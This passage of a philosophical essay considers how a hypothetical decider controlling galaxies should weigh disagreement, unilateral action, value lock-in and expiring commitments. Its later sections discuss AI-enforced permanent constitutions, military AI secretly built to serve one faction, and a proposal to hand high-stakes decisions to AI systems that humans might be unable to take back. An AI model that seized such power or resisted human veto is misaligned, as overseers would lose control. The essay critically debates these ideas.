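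All this assumes that when people disagree about values, somebody is mistaken. If there are no truths about values, a woman who wants cities and a man who wants forests may both be right by their own standards. An antirealist can still learn something about herself from disagreement. If a hundred people began with almost exactly her values, thought for ten years, and ninety of them came to reject her plan, she should expect that she probably would too. If the hundred had begun with very different values, she would learn much less from their rejection, although they might still have noticed a factual error, such as a mistaken belief that the settlers would be happy. A realist has more to learn from people unlike herself, because they are less likely to share her mistakes.

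### Majorities and shared mistakes

Condorcet's jury theorem is the best-known reason to trust a crowd over one person. If an odd number *n* of voters each have an independent probability *p* of choosing the correct one of two options, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With three voters and a *p* of 0.6, either all three are right or exactly two are:

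0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if *p* is above a half and 0 if it is below.

Voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes. A lying witness, for example, can mislead a whole jury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret ballots don't make votes independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and habits of thought.

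Two invented cases show how much this matters. In the mild case, the evidence is misleading 20 per cent of the time. Each voter is then right with probability 0.2, and otherwise with probability 0.7. In the severe case, the evidence is misleading 60 per cent of the time. Each voter is then right with probability 0.4, and otherwise with probability 0.9. Taken alone, a voter is right 60 per cent of the time in both cases:

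0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6

The table shows the probability that the majority is right.

| Voters | Independent, *p* = 0.6 | Independent, *p* = 0.4 | Mild shared error | Severe shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

If the decider only wanted to be right, and would be right 90 per cent of the time on her own, she should defer to 101 independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. She shouldn't defer to the voters with the mild shared error, and adding more of them wouldn't help, because the majority is wrong almost every time the evidence is misleading. In the severe case, the majority is right less often than any one voter.

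According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two main assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, that votes are independent and that voters are competent, are hard to satisfy together. To make votes independent, you have to consider each set of shared circumstances separately, but in some of those circumstances most people will be wrong. The entry therefore recommends a version in which voters only need to be competent more often than incompetent. Larger groups still do better, but they never become infallible.

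Nobody knows how likely a voter is to be right about a question like the best use of a galaxy, or whether that probability, *p* in Condorcet's jury theorem, is above a half. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. An antirealist could still let a crowd estimate whether the galaxy's settlers would be happy, but she couldn't use the theorem to show that the majority's preferences were better than hers. Nor would the majority's accuracy settle who is entitled to decide, which Estlund and others treat as a separate question.

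### The person who acts

A group's average judgement may be good even when its most optimistic member is badly wrong. This is dangerous if that member can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a step without the others, and each will take it if she judges its value to be positive. The step then happens too often, because the person who overrates it most is usually the one who takes it. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

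Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that sending out spacecraft now is really worth −1, and that each person's estimate contains a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the launch worthwhile. If *N* people estimate its value independently, the chance that at least one of them launches is

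1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*

This is about 50 per cent for four people and 97 per cent for twenty, although none of them is reckless or selfish.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share what they know, hold a vote, or follow existing laws that stop anyone from acting alone. They describe deferring to the group while keeping one's own opinion as "comply in action, defy in thought". People who can't communicate can instead set a higher threshold for acting on their own estimates. In a version of the model where everyone is initially equally uncertain whether the step is good or bad, four people do best if each acts only when her estimate is above 1. In the launch example, this would cut the chance of a mistaken launch from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

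A person can also ask what it would mean if she were the only one willing to act. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and three people each judge it correctly with probability 0.8. The decider judges it good, so on her own evidence it has an 80 per cent chance of being good. But if the other two could have carried it out and both judged it bad, the chance is

(0.8 × 0.2²) / (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.2

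It matters how the decider gained control of the galaxies. If she won a lottery, nobody else turned the opportunity down, and the unilateralist's curse gives her no special reason to doubt her judgement. If nineteen other people could have taken control and decided against it, she is probably in charge partly because she is unusually confident. If people differ in their values as well as their estimates, she may also be in charge because she wants something that hardly anyone else wants.

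Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem, because any one person could veto a decision. If the decider let nobody settle a galaxy until all eight billion people agreed, the most pessimistic person alive could block settlement even if everyone else wanted it.

The unilateralist's curse may have done some good in the past. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that history would have gone better if everyone had conformed. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against Bostrom and colleagues. They suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse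 partly made up for it. I think the critics' argument is good for experiments that people can abandon if they go badly, but much weaker for permanent claims on galaxies.

### What power does to judgement

Having power might itself make the decider's judgement worse. In an experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006), some students wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a letter E on their forehead. About a third of the students who had remembered having power drew it so that it looked correct to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with about an eighth of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking other people's perspectives.

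Later evidence has weakened this conclusion. *Many Labs 3* (2016), which repeated ten published experiments, included one from the same paper and found no clear effect of power on perspective-taking among thousands of participants. In a workplace study by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), professionals with more power tended to take less advice, according to their co-workers. This alone can't show that power was the cause, since people who ignore advice might also be more likely to get promoted.

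The decider can't learn much about herself from either result. Spending a few minutes remembering a time when you had power is very unlike controlling a thousand galaxies for a year, so a failed replication isn't much reassurance. MacAskill worries that dictators don't have to listen to opposing views. That seems a better reason for concern, and it doesn't depend on these experiments.

Even powerless people may overrate their ability to reason about values. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realise it. He wants humanity to correct such flaws before it builds extremely powerful technology. He thinks the name "long reflection" is misleading because it suggests that people only need more time. Thinking for longer can lead someone further astray if she is swayed by a clever but mistaken argument, a charismatic leader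 or a flattering adviser.

Dai's evidence is thin. He mentions FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder said he was making money to do good and later went to prison for fraud, and the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hoped to build a safe superintelligence. A commenter replies that FTX looks more like fraud and bad incentives than philosophical overconfidence, and that some people are much better at philosophy than others. Ord is sympathetic to Dai, but isn't sure what it would mean for humans to be bad at philosophy, and is encouraged by three thousand years of moral progress.

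The lack of feedback about values is a better reason to believe Dai's claim than his examples are. Good calibration usually depends on the kind of feedback weather forecasters get when they see whether it rained. The decider will get very little of it, because someone with a mistaken view of what makes life worth living might hold it for eighty years, or through a century of study, without anything happening to correct her.

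She may have to rely on other people instead. Another commenter on Dai's essay doubts that one person thinking alone could find the right theory of ethics, and attributes much of past moral progress to many people with different blind spots pointing out one another's errors. The decider would therefore probably reflect better with others. But they would have to be willing to tell her that she was wrong, which may be difficult if they hope to benefit from her decisions.

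## What to fix now and what to leave open

If the decider fixes a plan within her year, any mistakes that she and her advisers miss could last as long as the plan. How much this should worry her depends on how long any plan can last and whether people would use the galaxies better if she left the decision open.

### How something could last for millions of years

Few institutions have lasted even two thousand years, but in Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that past upheaval doesn't prove that upheaval will continue. A roulette ball bounces wildly before it settles in one slot. He thinks history has kept changing partly because rulers die without being able to choose their successors' values, and partly because inventions, plagues and foreign enemies upset their plans. Advanced technology might remove both causes of change.

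Suppose a dominant state wanted to keep its constitution forever. It could train an artificial general intelligence to understand and enforce the constitution, build police and military robots that obeyed it, and store copies of the system in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, the state could reload the original to check that their goals had not changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant. Two countries that could inspect each other's systems could make a permanent treaty in the same way.

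Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A dictator could instead design subjects who sincerely approved of him, and would then not need secret police. Democracies might do something similar without meaning to, by giving every new mind the accepted morality of the day, which would leave no new young generations to question it. People could even make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot might make his faith immune to evidence, and someone who chose to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to, would probably never undo the choice.

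Meanwhile there would be fewer surprises. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no new invention could overturn the existing order. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks, many governments could all be safe from conquest.

A regime doesn't need all these technologies at the start. If it can hold power for ten years, it might use them to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period, however long the period is. After twenty periods it would have lasted about ten million years, and its chance of getting that far is

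0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If a regime's risk of falling stays the same each year, it is almost certain to fall eventually. If the risk halves with each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. The argument therefore depends on rulers becoming more secure at least as fast as they extend their plans.

### Doubts about permanence

No regime has ever managed this, and each mechanism relies on machines that nobody has built. Even if the machines worked perfectly, an original copy of the enforcer could only show whether its successors had changed. It would help less with situations that the constitution's drafters had never imagined. Madison, for example, had no settled opinion about digital minds, so anyone who answered for him would in effect be writing new law.

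MacAskill's best historical example is the American founders, whose liberal values have lasted for 250 years in a modified form. Although that is only 0.025 per cent of a million years, the founders might turn out to have shaped the very long-term future if the United States built AI-enforced institutions based on those values. But their constitution also protected slavery, so whether their values have lasted depends on how loosely one describes them.

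An effect can also last even if no one could foresee whether it would be good. The decider might fix in place a rule that survives for a billion years and does the opposite of what she intended. MacAskill accepts that an effect can guide choices only if it predictably changes the future's expected value.

People who doubt that anyone can predict such effects often make an exception for extinction. Forethought's essay disputes this. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of space at around 50 per cent. Taking both chances as a half, the probability that nobody would ever use the galaxies is

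0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Most of the time, then, preventing extinction would only change who gets the galaxies. If the alternatives would use them just as well as humans, preventing extinction would do only about a quarter as much good as it first seemed. Anyone who thinks it is worth doing must at least believe that the alternatives wouldn't be much better than humans. So people who make the exception also rely on a prediction about how good different civilisations would be. This reply doesn't work against someone who thinks all such predictions are hopeless.

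Another objection is that values could lock in, but the ones that do are not likely to be good. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe The Future* that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake, so the best futures are much more likely than the worst. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, reply that people don't need to want harm to cause it. They argue that harm is also easier to do than good, because bodies and ecosystems need many parts to work together and damage to one part can ruin the whole. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people today, but hardly anyone could save as many. People will often harm strangers by mistake, or for a smaller benefit to themselves or those close to them.

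They add that no invention does as much good as weapons of mass destruction could do harm. Vaccination may be an exception, since it ended smallpox, which killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. But that took generations of work, whereas a nuclear war could begin in minutes, so the example partly supports their argument. The argument also applies to the decider's own plan, because nobody can repair the harm it does by accident if machines carry it out whatever people think.

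MacAskill describes a *lock-in paradox*, in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as tolerance, to prevent a more complete lock-in. Persson and Savulescu worry that a tolerant society would let intolerant movements grow until they could take over. They also doubt that concern for the distant future will ever become the world's leading ideal, since even MacAskill took a long time to accept it. They therefore favour making people less partial, partly by biomedical means. But that would be another way of locking in values, and people who were still partial would have to choose the changes.

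### A simple comparison

Let *L* be the value share the decider expects if she fixes her present plan. If she leaves the matter open, let *s* be the chance that people eventually reach a reflective choice, *h* the value share if they do, and *b* the value share if they don't. Leaving it open is better when

*sh* + (1 − *s*)*b* > *L*

Suppose *L* is 0.05 and *h* is 0.10. *L* can be this low for a plan she chose herself because her reflective values determine how good the plan is, and she hasn't finished reflecting. She might think there is a 5 per cent chance that her plan is exactly right and a 95 per cent chance that it is worthless. *h* matches Christiano's factor of 10.

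In a hopeful case, *s* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.01, because a failed process would waste most of the galaxies without doing anything terrible in them:

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.073

She should leave the matter open. In a darker case, *s* is 0.4 and *b* is −0.05, because failure would create more suffering than happiness:

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × (−0.05) = 0.01

Now she should fix her plan. The table shows the value of leaving the matter open if only one of the two numbers changes.

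| | Failure is worth 0.01 | Failure is worth −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent chance of a reflective choice | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| 40 per cent chance of a reflective choice | 0.046 | 0.01 |

Three of the four results are within 0.025 of her plan's 0.05, and nobody can estimate these numbers that accurately, so the break-even chance of success is more informative. An open process beats her plan if its chance of success is above about 44 per cent when failure is worth 0.01, or about 67 per cent when failure is worth −0.05.

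Her confidence in herself matters just as much. If she were sure that a century of study would leave her plan unchanged, *L* might be close to 1, and no process with an *h* of 0.10 could do as well. But if small differences in values would lose almost everything, both *L* and *h* fall, and her unfinished reflection becomes as dangerous as other people's disagreement.

The comparison leaves out legitimacy and conflict. If she has no right to overrule eight billion people, her plan's higher share of value doesn't give her one. War could also reduce the value of either choice, because people may resist her plan before the machines are ready or fight over galaxies she has left unclaimed.

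It assumes, too, that she already has control. A real person would probably have to seize it. Suppose an attempt has an even chance of success, and failure starts a conflict that leaves the future worth −0.05. The attempt is then worth

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × (−0.05) = 0

which is worse than leaving the matter open even in the darker case.

Other people can do the same calculation. Suppose ten people could each try to fix a plan, all of them do, and one succeeds at random. If the decider values each of the other nine plans at 0.002, she can expect

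0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0068

Again, she would do better in the darker case if a rule stopped all ten, including her. Each of the ten may be right that their own plan is best by their own values, so this problem, unlike the unilateralist's curse, can arise without anyone misjudging anything.

### Commitments that expire

The decider can fix some rules for a limited time and leave others open. She could, for example, ban claims on galaxies for twenty years at a time. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, especially where nobody yet knows enough to decide well. He includes laws on the use of space and the rights of AI systems. Laws could also expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years, which might suit a society whose machines think far faster than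 people do.

His example of success is Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. Because the first terms were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join. This is encouraging, but revising the terms of a satellite network was much easier for countries than taking back a galaxy would be.

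Jefferson thought laws should expire once most of their makers were dead, but MacAskill points out that this reason no longer applies if people stop dying. He suspects that over a long enough time we should treat someone's later self as a different person, so even an immortal generation couldn't bind itself forever.

MacAskill admits that expiry dates might also lead people to spend enormous resources competing for influence whenever a renewal was due. In economists' simple model of such contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal sides would each spend a quarter of what the prize is worth, so together they would waste half its value. The decider could reduce this waste by limiting how much depends on any one renewal. People would have much less reason to compete over a vote to keep the ban for another twenty years than over a vote to give the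 galaxies away permanently.

She could also have a rule take effect only when it was needed. Forethought's examples include limits on claiming resources in space that would begin once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, and MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance. Resources within the solar system matter too. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured a large part of it could outgrow every other country without fighting a war, and the outcome of later negotiations over the galaxies might then already be settled.

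### Fixing procedures instead of goals

The decider could fix how people choose and leave them free to choose what they like. For example, she could require the consent of two thirds of a randomly selected assembly before anyone claims a galaxy, and make only that rule permanent.

Constitutions offer some evidence about whether such rules last. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity, democracy or federalism. The clause has lasted for more than 75 years, including through reunification. But the country has been prosperous and its people have mostly supported democracy, so it is hard to tell how much difference the clause has made.

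A similar rule failed in France. In 1884, the parliament of the Third Republic banned any proposal to abolish the republican form of government. The ban was still law in July 1940, after Germany had defeated France, but nobody enforced it when parliament voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain write a new constitution.

The United States Constitution shows that an effective clause can protect something terrible. Until 1808, it forbade any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. The clause held for its full term, during which traders brought in tens of thousands more people. Congress then banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. Without an expiry date, the clause would have made abolishing the trade much harder.

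Procedures can also outlast the bargains that produced them. The same article of the Constitution says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. That rule still stands, although California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming. The decider's assembly, even if it seems fair today, might likewise seem absurd once nearly everyone lives in another galaxy.

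An AI enforcer might have prevented the French failure, since it could have refused to recognise Pétain's constitution. But it would have enforced a permanent clause protecting the slave trade just as strictly. The more reliable the enforcement, the more the decider needs a lawful way to change the rule.

### Banning a few atrocities and spreading power

If the decider fears that later people will do something terrible, she could permanently forbid slavery, torture and a few other things, and leave everything else open. This would raise *b*. She could also prevent anyone from taking control, which would raise *s* by making a thoughtful choice more likely. The table starts from the darker case and uses invented figures for how much each measure would help.

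| Choice | *s* | *b* | Expected value share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything open | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ban atrocities | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Spread power | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.0325 |
| Do both | 0.55 | 0 | 0.055 |

Neither measure alone would beat her plan's 0.05, but both together would. The ban would be worthwhile even if it contained a mistake. If it wrongly forbade something so valuable that *h* fell from 0.10 to 0.09, the ban on atrocities would by itself yield 0.036, far better than 0.01.

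The contents of the list would matter a great deal. A list written in 1700 might have banned blasphemy and left out slavery, and Yudkowsky expected that he would get several items wrong if he wrote one. Forethought's essay also raises the possibility that a few minimal norms could lead inexorably to a more thorough lock-in. Someone would have to decide what counted as torture and inspect every galaxy for it, and an inspector with that much power might start enforcing other things. A short list is therefore safer than a long one. Later generations should be able to add items and, with much more difficulty, remove them.

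Spreading power requires making takeovers difficult as well as distributing galaxies. Forethought's proposals deal mainly with AI. A small group could seize a country if the country's military AI was built to obey one leader, if it was secretly built to serve someone, or if nobody else had access to equally capable systems. MacAskill therefore proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, have more than one branch of government oversee it, and limit even senior executives' access to it. To keep power spread between countries, he would build on the bargaining power of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which make essential parts of the equipment for advanced AI.

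He also thinks a leading country should want to share, because 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. That is true for someone with bounded values, but someone with linear values would value both equally, at 0.8 of the whole pie. People who want as many galaxies as possible may need a different reason to share, such as the damage a fight would do.

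The two measures can conflict, because a ban needs someone strong enough to enforce it everywhere, while spreading power is meant to ensure that nobody is that strong. Several independent enforcers might be a reasonable compromise, provided that no single one could block action against an atrocity.

### Viatopia

Choosing between these measures would be easier if people agreed on what they were for. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes a target that MacAskill calls *viatopia*, a society that hasn't yet reached a near-best future but is heading for one, even if nobody knows what that future would look like. MacAskill defines a near-best future as one with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, but there could be others.

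The name means "by way of this place". Lost hikers may not know where they should end up, but they can still see the sense in climbing to higher ground. MacAskill contrasts this approach with *utopianism*, which aims at a particular ideal society, and *protopianism*, which deals with the most urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias often look horrifying now, so he expects ours to horrify our descendants. But he thinks solving one problem at a time gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as they might with superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at everything).

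The philosopher John Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and be hard to overturn.

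He offers this list as provisional, and some of the items conflict. If viatopia is too stable, people may be unable to leave it even for something better, but if it is too easy to leave, someone may leave for something worse. Persson and Savulescu would add that technology makes it easier to do harm, so having more of it isn't clearly good for a society whose members still favour their own.

The definition also gives no test for whether a society meets it. People can't check that they are on track for a near-best future if they don't know what one looks like. They can check more modest things, such as whether critics go unpunished, whether governments have ever reversed a major decision, and whether one group could seize control. These checks would be more useful to the decider than the definition.

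### Handing decisions to AI systems that reflect

A viatopia in which people could reflect as much as they liked might still fail if they didn't want to, or ignored the conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, therefore argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that humanity should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger wants these systems to think carefully about ethics and change their aims when they meet a better argument, rather than preserve today's values.

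Such AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because designers could aim for virtue, which evolution didn't do. They could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with dangers that develop too quickly for human committees. They might notice moral errors that our society, like earlier ones, is making without knowing it. Advice alone might not correct these errors, since people often accept a moral argument without acting on it. They might do the same if an AI advised them to take the suffering of wild animals or digital minds seriously.

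The author compares three kinds of world. In the first, civilisation pursues the correct values. In the second, it pursues a compromise among reasonable moral views, and the author guesses that this world is worth less than a tenth as much as the first. In the third, no moral view guides civilisation, and the author guesses that this world is worth less than a tenth as much as the second. They expect a successful handover to produce the first world if moral realism is true and the second if it isn't. Without a handover, they expect the third.

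The systems would negotiate the compromise like a parliament. If half of humanity would become totalists after reflection, totalists would get half the seats. The rest might go to people who see no moral reason to create extra happy lives, and to people who think a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above a certain level.

Suppose realism is false, the compromise is worth 0.1 and the unguided world is worth 0.01. If a failed handover is worth nothing, a handover needs only a 10 per cent chance of success to match the unguided world. But if a failed handover would be as bad as the compromise is good, the handover needs a 55 per cent chance. The argument therefore depends heavily on how badly a handover could go wrong.

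Bentham's Bulldog would wait for strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims, reasoned well about ethics, had stable preferences and didn't want to lock in their current views. The systems would also have to prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then advise humans on larger decisions before making any alone. The handover could happen gradually if societies gave digital minds political rights and those minds eventually outnumbered human voters.

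Good moral reasoning may be the hardest of these conditions to test, because nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check it against. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems do philosophy better than the best humans, and acting only on plans that systems from several companies agree on. But philosophers disagree with one another and might favour systems that share their views. Systems trained on much the same writing could also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

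MacAskill sees reason for hope because he thinks designers are more likely to give an AI a good enough way of reasoning about morality than good enough moral values. An AI can correct slight flaws in its reasoning, but it will probably try to preserve slightly flawed values. But he doubts that companies will build AIs that do their own moral reasoning, because companies want models to make predictable judgements and avoid controversy.

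Another objection is that handing control to AI systems would take away people's right to govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping humans in charge would exclude far more beings than it protected. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided how to use the rest of space. And if making good decisions justifies a government, those who make better decisions have a stronger claim to govern.

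The last reply assumes the instrumentalist view that Estlund and Thomas Christiano reject. The argument from numbers has a different weakness. If a company can create a billion digital voters and choose their opinions, giving each one a vote gives the company a billion votes. The offer of the solar system is more attractive, because many people care mostly about what happens near home. It would do little to satisfy someone who objects to what the systems would do elsewhere.

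The systems' conclusions might also seem alien to us. Bentham's Bulldog answers that values will drift a long way over millions of years unless someone locks them in, so human control wouldn't keep the future familiar either. They also argue that if you would want something after thinking it through, you have a reason to want it now. Carlsmith's galaxy Joe example is a problem for the second point because a person may have many idealised selves who want different things. The first point is stronger, though a person can reasonably prefer gradual drift that people could resist over drift that machines carry out on their behalf.

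Handing power to AI systems might be impossible to undo. Bentham's Bulldog says it isn't obvious that leaving power with humans is safer, because humans have also locked in harmful institutions, and suggests a legal process for people to take power back. That process would help only if the AI systems obeyed it, because by then they would be much more capable than humans and would control the courts.

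The essay compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen at chess. But the beginner and Carlsen both want to win, and they will soon know whether a move was a mistake. If an AI wants to turn a forest galaxy into something no human can understand, a veto may be the only protection against a mistake in the AI's values. People would sometimes veto a plan that was better. The decider could accept that risk for permanent claims on galaxies and still let AI systems decide anything that people could later reverse.
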